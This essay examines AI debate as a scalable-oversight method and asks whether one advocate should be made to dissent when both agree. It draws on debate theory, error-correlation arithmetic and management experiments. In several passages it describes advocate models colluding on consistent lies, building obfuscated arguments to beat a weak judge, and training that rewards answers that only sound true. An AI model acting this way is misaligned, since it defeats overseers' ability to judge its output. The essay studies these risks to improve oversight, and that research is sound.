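# Should oversight protocols force AI advocates to dissent when they agree?

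## What a debate protocol can do when both advocates agree

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two models, called advocates or debaters, argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Researchers usually assign the two advocates opposite sides. When both would give the same answer without being assigned a side, the protocol's designers have to decide what the second advocate should do.

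Suppose a company wants a program that reads a string of letters and returns the length of the longest run of identical letters, so that "aabbb" gives 3. A strong model writes one. Two copies of that model, each working alone, call the program correct, and a weaker model has to accept or reject it. Programs of this kind often compare the current run with the longest so far only when the letter changes, so they never count a run that reaches the end of the string. A program with this bug returns 2 for "aabbb". The two copies may have checked for the bug and found that the program doesn't have it, or they may both have missed it, in which case their agreement is a false consensus, meaning agreement on a wrong answer. Running the program on "aabbb" would show whether it has the bug, but the example stands for work where no such test exists or nobody thinks of the right input.

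### Weak judges, debate and consultancy

The most capable model of its day has to be supervised by a weaker judge, because no stronger one is available. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that language models can draw on far more information than any person supervising them, which makes subtle mistakes and selective use of evidence hard to spot. Developers train models on ratings of their output, so if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces answers that merely sound true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. Research on how weaker judges can supervise stronger models is called scalable oversight.

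Michael and colleagues used people as advocates in their debates, as stand-ins for future AI systems. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and the experimenters randomly assign each advocate one answer to defend. The judge records a starting probability for each answer. Both advocates write opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and advocates take turns until the judge ends the debate. An advocate's score is log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that advocate's answer. If the judge stops at 80% for one answer, its defender scores −0.32 and the opponent scores −2.32. Conceding a point can only lower an advocate's own score.

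In consultancy, the baseline against which researchers measure debate, a single advocate argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In Michael and colleagues' version, the advocate defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The advocate gets twice the space per turn, so that the judge reads as much argument as in a debate.

Assigning sides has several uses in an experiment. A judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time, which leaves ample room to measure whether a protocol helps. Assignment also simulates an expert who misleads whenever it benefits from doing so; the same group describes its consultancy as a worst-case version of training from human feedback. In a debate, assignment guarantees that one advocate has a reason to refute each claim.

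Assigning answers to advocates also has a drawback. An ordinary AI assistant gives the answer it favours, so a consultant that must defend an answer it thinks is wrong is an easy baseline to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) therefore adds two "open" protocols. In open consultancy, the single advocate argues for the answer it would choose. In open debate, one advocate does the same and the other must take the opposite side. These protocols are closer to real use, where a supervisor has no answer key and so can't assign the right answer to one advocate and the wrong answer to the other. The supervisor can only ask one model what it thinks and then decide what the other should do.

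### Four ways to handle the agreement

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate as a game in which the two opening answers "may be the same". Later designers have had roughly four options for handling agreement, and each would give the judge of the letter-counting program a different text.

The designer can order one copy to argue against the program, as open debate does. This is forced dissent, meaning disagreement produced by instruction or reward, whatever the advocate believes. If the bug is there, a copy ordered to find fault may look harder than it did before and find the input "aabbb", whose five letters the judge can trace through the code by hand. If the program is sound, that copy still has to object. It might complain that the program returns 0 for an empty string, which is the right result, or it might assert that "aabbb" returns 2, and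 then the verdict depends on whether the judge traces the code correctly. Either way, the judge reads one defence and one attack. Unless the designer says so, the judge never learns that both copies had thought the program correct.

Sampled disagreement produces a dissenter without ordering any advocate to dissent. The designer puts the question to one model many times, or to several models, and keeps answers that differ. Suppose nineteen of twenty runs call the program correct and one calls it faulty. The judge then reads the reasoning of one run from each side. The dissenting run reached its conclusion without being told to, though possibly by mistake. A transcript with one speaker on each side also doesn't show the judge that the runs split nineteen to one. If all twenty runs agree, the designer has paid for the extra runs and still has no dissent.

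A free critic chooses its own side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a protocol with a free critic on programming and logic problems. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. The critic reads the solution, reasons about it, and declares whether it agrees, and it cannot switch afterwards. In the letter-counting case, the judge would read the program, the proposer's defence, and the critic's agreement and reasons, perhaps that it traced the program on four strings and got the right answer each time. The judge could check those reasons. If none of the four strings ends in its longest run, the critic's tests could not have exposed the bug.

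Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers try a debate in which both sides could argue for the same answer. Whether this still counts as debate is disputed. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described their protocol to a wider audience in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one commenter called it "a scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research should test the adversarial setting. The authors acknowledged that their version is not adversarial. The objection is strongest where an advocate might have a reason to deceive, because a critic that is allowed to agree can let a bad program through.

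The last option is to skip the debate and report the agreement to the judge. The judge reads the task, the program, and a statement that two copies of the model independently found the program correct. It can then accept the program, trace the code itself, or hold the program back until someone tests it. How much weight the judge should give the agreement depends on how often both advocates make the same mistake. Two copies of one model have the same training and presumably share many blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two programmers who trained in different places.

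Designers can also combine these options by ordering an attack and telling the judge that the attacker had found nothing wrong before receiving the order.

### Three procedures from management research

Since the 1970s, management researchers have run experiments comparing remedies for the same problem in human committees. Three procedures recur in this research.

In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposal without having to offer another. In The Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams*, one person proposes a plan and another searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies, either in a written report or in a live confrontation that the decision makers watch. The decision makers can then accept the plan, change it or start again. The critic need not believe the criticism. A Macmillan textbook counts counterarguments as devil's advocacy even when nobody sincerely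 holds them. The nearest AI protocol uses a fault-finding critic, which would tell the judge that the program fails on "aabbb" but would not write a better one. Kenton and colleagues tried two instructions in 2026. One was of this type and told the critic to present the strongest evidence against a solution. The other told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that matter.

Dialectical inquiry compares a plan with a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. In The Open University's description, a proposal group writes a plan and lists its assumptions. A counter-proposal group looks for a plausible contrary to each assumption and builds its own plan on the results. Both groups argue before a review group. Then everyone reviews the assumptions together, discards the poor ones, and writes a new plan based on the rest. Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving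 Technologies*, used a related procedure with student teams running simulated firms. Three vice presidents drew up conflicting plans from the same data, defended them in a timed debate, and then agreed on a joint plan. The most similar AI protocol is the assigned debate between two answers, in which one advocate might argue that a program returns 3 for "aabbb" and the other that it returns 2. But an assigned debate ends with one of the two answers, while dialectical inquiry usually ends with a plan that neither side proposed. Dialectical inquiry also shares a problem with debates between agreeing AI advocates, which is finding someone to argue the other side. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that firms could find people willing to attack a plan by contradicting it completely.

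In the consensus method, members discuss freely until all of them can accept one decision. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reports that when groups seek consensus without a set procedure, a few members tend to do most of the talking, the group tends to settle before it has explored alternatives, and ideas tend to get little critical examination. A paper on action research hosted by ALARA, an association for practitioners in that field, distinguishes consensual processes, which identify and record existing agreement, from dialectical ones, which start from disagreements and try to turn them into agreements. The AI counterpart of the consensus method is a discussion in which models exchange answers and reasons until they converge. The two copies in the opening case would finish such a discussion almost at once, because they already agreed.

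The management evidence carries over to AI debate only loosely in one respect, because management groups make their own decisions. The students in Chanin and Shapiro's study wrote the final plan they had argued about, and even decision makers who only watch a devil's advocate know the business and can send a plan back for revision. AI advocates argue before an outside judge who knows less than they do and who, in most experiments, can only pick an answer or accept or reject one. Criticism may help a committee simply by making its members think again. In AI debate, the advocates' second thoughts help the judge only if they lead to an argument the judge can follow.

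### Verdicts, training signals and how to score them

A protocol can serve two goals. One is to reach a better verdict on the question at hand, such as whether the company should accept this program. Here the advocates are fixed, somebody runs the protocol each time a question comes up, and the protocol is good if the judge tends to be right.

The other goal is a better training signal. Developers turn the judge's verdicts on many thousands of questions into rewards that change how the advocates behave. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge model votes eight times on each solution. If it votes to accept the solution six times, the solution's author receives *r* = 0.75 and the critic receives 1 − *r* = 0.25. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the model can state its answer without a debate.

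A protocol may do well on one of these goals and badly on the other. An attack on a sound program may mislead a judge today, but over a long training run the prospect of attacks may teach advocates not to make claims that an opponent could refute. The two kinds of judging error also affect training differently. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Rewards can even work against an instruction. For example, a critic whose prompt lets it confirm a correct solution earns 1 − 1 = 0 if it wins all eight votes for accepting that solution. Most experiments on AI debate measure verdicts by models not trained to debate, and Kenton and colleagues said in 2024 that such measurements are only a proxy for a protocol's value in training.

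The usual measure of a verdict is judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge decides correctly. It works well when right and wrong answers are equally common, as in assigned debates, but less well when advocates choose their own answers. Strong advocates are mostly right, so a judge can score highly by accepting whatever they propose, without catching them when they agree on a wrong answer.

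For this reason Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones. For each class, let *h* be the number of answers in that class the judge labels correctly, and *e* the judge's total number of errors. The F1 score for the class is 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. Suppose three judges each assess the same 100 programs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty.

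| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Checks each program, with some errors | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0.45 | 0 |

The judge who accepts everything makes 20 errors, so its F1 is 160/180 = 0.89 for correct programs and 0 for faulty ones. The checking judge also makes 20 errors, but its F1 is 128/148 = 0.86 for correct programs and 32/52 = 0.62 for faulty ones. The two judges therefore have the same accuracy but very different macro-F1 scores.

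Macro-F1 also has a weakness, since in the bottom row the coin-tosser scores slightly higher than the judge who accepts everything, though neither judge's verdicts give any information about the program. The commenter who doubted that a free critic makes a debate also warned that macro-F1 is higher for whichever protocol leads judges to split their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues agreed and recalculated their comparisons with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus one. It is zero for any judge whose verdicts do not depend on whether the answer is right.

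## What theory says about agreement and forced opposition

The theory behind AI debate doesn't require the advocates to disagree. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, the advocates choose their own answers, and the judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

### Why honesty should win

Suppose Alice, one of the advocates, says something false. Bob gains if Alice loses, so he has a reason to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Alice can defend the statement with another falsehood and Bob can attack that one too, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The argument depends on the authors' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it is true, liars tend to lose, and training advocates against copies of themselves should make them honest.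 The authors hope that training ends in an equilibrium, where neither advocate could do better by changing strategy alone, and that both advocates then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every pro and con of both places, because each advocate picks the point it expects to win on. They show that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy and leave the central claim about lying to be tested by experiments.

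Two well-trained advocates with the same knowledge would usually give the same answer, so on this theory agreement is a normal result of success. Irving and colleagues allow for it, and contrast their game on this point with legal argument and competitive debating. Nobody rewards an advocate for fooling the judge, which would amount to training it to deceive. If both advocates say Alaska, Bob can still win by exposing a false reason in Alice's case or by giving a better one. The scheme can work without Bob attacking Alaska, as long as Alice expects that he would attack a lie.

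The authors did assign a liar in their own experiment. One advocate argued for the true digit in a picture of a handwritten number and the other for a wrong one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, chosen by the advocates. It sided with the honest advocate on 88.9% of images, but identified the digit on only 59.4% when shown six random pixels. The authors reasoned that if an honest advocate beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a well-trained advocate would adopt it. They included the liar to test that incentive, not to find out whether a supervisor should order an advocate to argue against its own view to reach a better verdict.

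### Paying advocates to agree

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both advocates for honest agreement instead, but rejected the idea. No one has a definition of honesty on which to base such a reward, so the advocates could collude on lies that sound consistent.

Suppose two copies of a model each earn a point whenever they agree and the judge accepts their answer. In the letter-counting case, both copies earn the point by calling the program correct, whether or not it has the bug. If one copy finds the bug and reports it, both lose the point. In a zero-sum game, that copy would gain by reporting it. Two copies of one model may not need to communicate to collude, since each can presumably predict what the other will say.

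Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to collude, but only for advocates that are trying to score well. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that their debate experiments assume two advocates who really oppose each other, and that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

Whether an advocate can agree and still win also depends on what the judge decides. In the 2018 game, the judge picks the better advocate, so Bob can agree with Alice about Alaska and still win. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, the critic loses whenever the judge accepts the answer, so Bob could not agree with Alice and win under that scoring rule.

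### The trouble with defending a falsehood

Forced dissent would be fairly safe if lying were always harder than refuting a lie, because an advocate who had to attack a correct answer would lose. But the 2018 argument put no limit on the advocates' computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest strategy might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The difficulty also appeared in practice when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters (*Debate update*). They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

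If the program under review is sound but runs to a hundred thousand lines, an advocate who has to attack it might make forty technical claims about how its parts interact, one of them false, which together imply a failure. The defender may know that the program works, and so that one of the claims must be wrong, without being able to say which. The judge then reads an unrefuted attack that an advocate free to agree would have had no reason to write.

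*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the second advocate's job. One advocate, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two examine it further. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins. Faced with the forty technical claims, an estimator can give many of them low probabilities without knowing which one is false, and the prover has to show that the estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

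The estimator never has to defend the opposite of what it believes. If a subclaim looks sound, the estimator can give it a 95% probability. The drawback is that the judge will reject some correct arguments. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The definition of stability had to be corrected after an error was found in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Suppose an argument has fifty independent steps, all of which must hold. If each step is 99% likely, the conclusion is 61% likely, but at 98% per step it is only 36% likely. An estimator could defeat that argument by being slightly pessimistic, even if every step is true. *How to Avoid Debate*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, drops the opponent altogether and studies protocols with a single prover.

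### When an attack on a consensus pays

These theorems describe what ideal advocates would do. A supervisor with two existing models and a fallible judge can learn a lot from simpler arithmetic. If two advocates each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and each question has two possible answers, how strongly their agreement indicates a correct answer depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

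| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 74 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 14 |
| Advocates disagree | 32 | 12 |
| Advocates agree | 68 | 88 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 84% |

If the advocates' errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the other column, each advocate is still right on 80 of 100 questions, but 14 of its 20 mistakes coincide with the other's, so the advocates agree more often and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

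Consider the 88 agreed questions in the shared-errors column. A supervisor who accepts every agreed answer is right on 74 of them. Alternatively, the supervisor can order one advocate to attack each agreed answer and let the judge decide. Every false consensus the judge overturns adds a correct verdict, and every true consensus it overturns removes one. Let *c* be the share of agreed answers that are right, *t* the share of false consensuses the judge overturns, and *f* the share of true ones it overturns. Forced dissent improves accuracy only if

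(1 − *c*) × *t* > *c* × *f*.

If the judge is equally accurate in both cases, with accuracy *a*, then *t* = *a* and *f* = 1 − *a*, and the condition reduces to *a* > *c*. The judge must be right more often than the consensus, which here means more than 84% of the time. The judge who checked each program in the earlier scoring example was right on 80% of correct programs and 80% of faulty ones. It would overturn about 11 of the 14 false consensuses and about 15 of the 74 true ones, for a net loss of about four correct answers. A judge who is right 90% of the time would produce a net gain of about five. With independent errors the threshold is 94%, so even the 90% judge would produce a net loss.

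The more accurate the advocates are, the more accurate a judge must be to improve on their agreed answers. If each advocate were right 95% of the time and the correlation between their errors stayed the same, their agreed answers would be right about 97% of the time, and a judge who could beat that would hardly be weak.

A judge who is reluctant to overturn a consensus needs much less skill to help. Since there are 74 true consensuses for every 14 false ones, the judge must overturn false ones at more than 5.3 times the rate of true ones to do more good than harm. A judge who overturns 40% of false consensuses and 5% of true ones corrects between five and six answers and spoils fewer than four, although it would be right only 67.5% of the time on an even mix of true and false answers. This is an argument for telling the judge that the advocates agreed before one of them was ordered to attack,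 because a judge who doesn't know this has no reason to be extra suspicious of the attack.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from one model. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, the first vote was unanimous on 746 questions and wrong on 100 of them. The researchers then retrieved documents that supported other answers and asked the model again, telling it that it could change its answer but did not have to. Across their tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong consensuses flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Wrong consensuses were therefore more likely to flip, but MedQA had far more correct ones, 646 in all. At the lower end of both ranges, the challenge would overturn 14 wrong answers and 21 right ones, and at the upper end roughly 26 and 36. Some of the flipped wrong answers would also change to other wrong answers.

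Wang and colleagues used the challenge and a check on whether the eight sets of reasons supported one another to decide which questions to pass to a clinician. The challenge could not change any answers. Their system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers.

The rule also changes when one kind of error does more damage than the other. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much damage as rejecting a right one, where rejection means sending the work back. Forced dissent then does less damage on average than accepting every agreed answer if *k* × (1 − *c*) × *t* > *c* × *f*. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers meets this condition if *a* > *c* / (*c* + *k*(1 − *c*)). In the shared-errors example, the required accuracy falls from 84% to 73% at *k* = 2 and to 51% at *k* = 5.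 Above *k* = 5.3, rejecting every agreed answer does less damage than accepting them all, so the judge has to do better than rejecting them all. At *k* = 10, that requires an accuracy of 65%.

The break-even rule covers verdicts but not incentives. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate the gap with OpenTrust, a deliberately empty protocol in which the judge believes whatever the advocate says. They argue that OpenTrust would beat any protocol that relies on a weak judge's own assessment, because current models mostly tell the truth. But it would also reward a liar as much as a truthful advocate. They therefore measure how much better an advocate scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, a difference that is zero under OpenTrust. If a judge gives probability 0.8 to a truthful advocate's answer and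 0.6 to a lying one's, the difference in log scores is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29.

A protocol that accepts every consensus is OpenTrust with two advocates. It may produce better verdicts than forced dissent while giving the advocates no reason to be honest.

### How often models make the same mistake

The example's 84% depends on an assumed overlap of 14%. Researchers have measured the overlap for real models, usually as a correlation ρ between errors, where zero means independence and one means that two equally accurate models fail on exactly the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the chance that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong:

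*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both error rates at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so an overlap of 14% corresponds to ρ = 0.625. An older measure, error consistency, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It gives the same number here, (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to questions with more than two options and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

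For recent models, the correlation is somewhat lower than in the example. Chen (2026) tested fifteen models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The correlation between two models averaged 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Gorbett and colleagues found 0.25 for the written verdicts of fifteen open-weight models, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The table shows what each figure would mean for two advocates who are each right 80% of the time.

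| Source of the correlation | ρ | Both wrong | Agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, written verdicts | 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 89% |
| Chen, harder benchmark | 0.38 | 10% | 80% | 87% |
| Chen, easier mix | 0.46 | 11% | 83% | 86% |
| Chen, easier mix, same family | 0.53 | 12% | 85% | 85% |
| Worked example | 0.625 | 14% | 88% | 84% |

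These figures are averages over pairs of unequal accuracy, so the conversion is rough. By this estimate, the bar for an equally accurate judge is still 85% to 89%, much closer to the values in the shared-errors column than to those in the independent column.

Using advocates from different developers helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the 80% example, that would raise the accuracy of agreed answers only from 88% to 89%. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead chose groups of five models whose responses to unrelated prompts differed most in structure, measured by how poorly the texts compressed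 together. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

Questions with more options expose more errors, because two models that are both wrong can choose different answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. If the 14 joint errors in the example came from four-option questions and matched 60% of the time, about eight would be false consensuses and the other six would be disagreements. Agreed answers would then be right 90% of the time.

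Shared errors often come from a common convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which all four models on a panel agreed and were marked wrong, and counts four of the six as real errors. On one problem, every model gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the reference answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. A critic ordered to find fault might well have questioned the units, but a critic or judge that follows the same convention could just as easily overlook them.

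Model judges may share these blind spots, which makes the break-even condition harder to meet. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. Such a judge would overturn fewer false consensuses than expected from its overall accuracy.

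A supervisor without an answer key doesn't know *c*, so can't apply the rule directly. As a partial remedy, Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error, which the supervisor can detect without knowing the answer. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and without labels the check could prove that 2% to 11% was. These models answered in a single word without reasoning first, so current advocates might do better. The check also misses shared errors when both models consistently prefer the false claim.

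### What forced and sampled dissent leave out

When an advocate is free to object, the fact that it objects is evidence, whatever its argument. In the shared-errors example, the first advocate's answer is right 80% of the time. That rises to 84% when a second advocate independently reaches the same answer and falls to 50% when the second advocate disagrees. An advocate ordered to disagree will object whether or not it reached the same answer, so the mere fact of its objection leaves the figure at 80%. The judge can then learn only from the content of the argument, and a capable advocate can make a weak case sound strong.

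Sampling for disagreement has a matching flaw. If a model dissents in 10% of draws, the chance of at least one dissent is 65% in ten draws (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% in twenty, so a supervisor who keeps drawing until one appears will nearly always succeed. On a more doubtful question, where 40% of draws dissent, ten draws include at least one dissent 99% of the time. The judge therefore learns very little from the fact that a dissent exists, and much more from the number of dissents. Exactly one dissent in ten draws is almost ten times as likely at the 10% rate as at the 40% rate, while exactly four are over twenty times as likely at the 40% rate.

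Even the number of matching answers mostly measures how consistently the model favours one answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of fifty answers to each question on a graduate-level science test. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. A smaller version of the model reached that level of agreement less often and was slightly more accurate overall.

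Sampling one model repeatedly averages out its random errors but not its consistent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this for rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors were correlated at 0.91 between two draws from the same model and at 0.59 between draws from different models. Subtracting a model's average error on each question left the errors of its separate draws almost uncorrelated. A numerical error is not the same as a wrong verdict, but with a correlation of 0.91 in the 80% example, two copies would agree on 97% of questions and be right on 81% of those, barely better than one copy alone.

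Asking several different models gives the supervisor a better chance of finding a correct dissenter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong, at least one model had the correct answer and could have argued for it without being told to dissent. The judge would still have to distinguish that model from models that dissent wrongly on other questions.

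Some mistakes can't be caught by any such search. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and every model was wrong on 17 of the problems. Ordering a model to dissent could still produce an objection to a wrong answer on one of those problems, but the dissenting model would also have failed to solve the problem.

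## Management experiments on devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

Since 1969, management researchers have tested whether staged disagreement improves decisions. In some experiments, groups argued until they had a plan of their own. In others, one person read a plan and an objection, then decided alone, much as a weak judge does. Staged disagreement did not help equally in the two settings.

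### Counter-plan or critique

*A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (Mason, 1969) brought dialectical inquiry into business planning. Managers often approve a plan without examining the assumptions it rests on. Mason argued that existing planning techniques often failed to expose those assumptions and suggest better ones, and wanted a technique that would do both.

The first trial took place at RMK Abrasives. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) recounts that the top executives had split into two groups with almost completely opposed views of how the company worked. They had to decide before anyone could test either view. Mason presented both cases to them in a structured debate, using the company's ordinary figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every figure could support either plan. The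 executives disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret the figures, though they had thought they were arguing about the figures themselves. After watching the debate, they drew up a new plan.

The executives at RMK Abrasives already disagreed, so Mason only had to stage the argument between them, not tell anyone to dissent. The closest AI equivalent is a debate between two models that reached different answers on their own.

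In strategic assumption analysis, which Emshoff and Mitroff published in 1978, participants build a counter-plan by negating the original plan's assumptions. They then rate both sets of assumptions for importance and certainty before deciding which to keep. In the letter-counting case, the program's author might have assumed that a different letter follows every run. The negation is that a run can end the string, which suggests the test input "aabbb". But someone has to list the assumption first, and two copies of a model with the same blind spot might both leave it out.

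The field researchers generally concluded that dialectical inquiry helped managers understand ill-defined problems. But none of them compared it with another method, and executives who spend days examining their assumptions may plan better whatever format they use.

Cosier (1981), in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning*, questioned whether the counter-plan was needed. If the benefit comes from making people examine their assumptions, a devil's advocate's critique might be enough. Mitroff replied in 1982 that dialectical inquiry may be best for discovering radically new alternatives, and controlled experiments for choosing among alternatives once the list is reasonably complete.

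The concession in Mitroff's reply matters a good deal for AI debate, because a weak judge usually chooses among answers that have already been proposed.

### Individuals who read both sides

Cosier and several colleagues studied the dispute in laboratory experiments. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, found that dialectical inquiry generally did not produce significantly better objective results than the alternatives. Simko describes two experiments from this work.

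In one experiment, 84 MBA students predicted an outcome from numerical cues, much as an analyst might estimate a product's market share from the price of its raw material. They received predictions as advice, which conflicted in some trials and largely agreed in others. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made their own predictions no more accurate. Evaluating a debate protocol by asking judges whether it helped them could therefore easily lead to the wrong choice.

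In the other experiment, 108 undergraduates managed a small simulated shop that sold two products. They made eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and promotion. After the second round, some students received a single expert plan, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counter-plan, and some nothing. The first three conditions correspond fairly well to consultancy, a fault-finding critic and an assigned debate, respectively. Students with a plan and a critique earned more profit than those with a counter-plan or a single plan in all three markets tested, each of which had different underlying rules. In two of the markets, they also earned more than students who received nothing, but in the other they did not.

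Cosier and Schwenk offered an explanation in 1980, after an experiment in which 96 undergraduates predicted companies' price/earnings ratios from the current ratio (which measures whether a company can pay its short-term debts), inventory turnover, and the ratio of debt to equity. They argued that a critique encourages people to examine the expert's assumptions and form their own from the data, without pushing them to choose between two contradictory plans.

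A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose the true price/earnings ratio is 5, plus twice the current ratio, plus inventory turnover, minus three times the debt-to-equity ratio. For a company with values of 2, 6 and 1 on those three measures, that gives 5 + 4 + 6 − 3 = 12. An expert who ignores debt predicts 15, and a rival who ignores inventory turnover predicts 6. A student who picks either prediction is wrong, and so is one who averages them to get 10.5. A critique saying only that the expert ignored debt contains no number, but a student who then checks how debt affected earlier companies' ratios could work out the right answer.

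The same thing can happen in an AI debate when both advocates defend wrong answers. Experimenters who assign sides prevent this by ensuring that one of the two answers is correct, which a supervisor without an answer key can't do. If two models agree on a wrong answer to an open-ended question, and the protocol requires one of them to defend a different answer, the judge may have to choose between two wrong answers. Requiring one model to criticise the agreed answer instead avoids that problem, provided the judge is allowed to reject that answer without choosing another.

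Other early results were less clear-cut. In 1982, Schwenk gave some students both a critique and a counter-plan. This combination and the critique alone both did better than the counter-plan alone or the expert alone. Chanin and Shapiro objected that a proper dialectical inquiry already includes criticism, so Schwenk's combination was not a new method. Cosier (1980), in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance*, found no significant overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, although the order in which participants met three decision contexts mattered. Also in 1980, Cosier and Aplin mailed a case and a committee report to planners at United Way of America, a charity, and asked each for a plan. The judges consistently gave low ratings to plans from the dialectical inquiry condition and thought them far too cautious.

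Much of this research used tasks in which people predict a number from several cues. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that such tasks had biased the comparison between the two methods, and their own results suggested that presentation order might have an effect. If every participant reads the plan before the counter-plan, an experimenter can't tell whether they favour the plan on its merits or because they saw it first.

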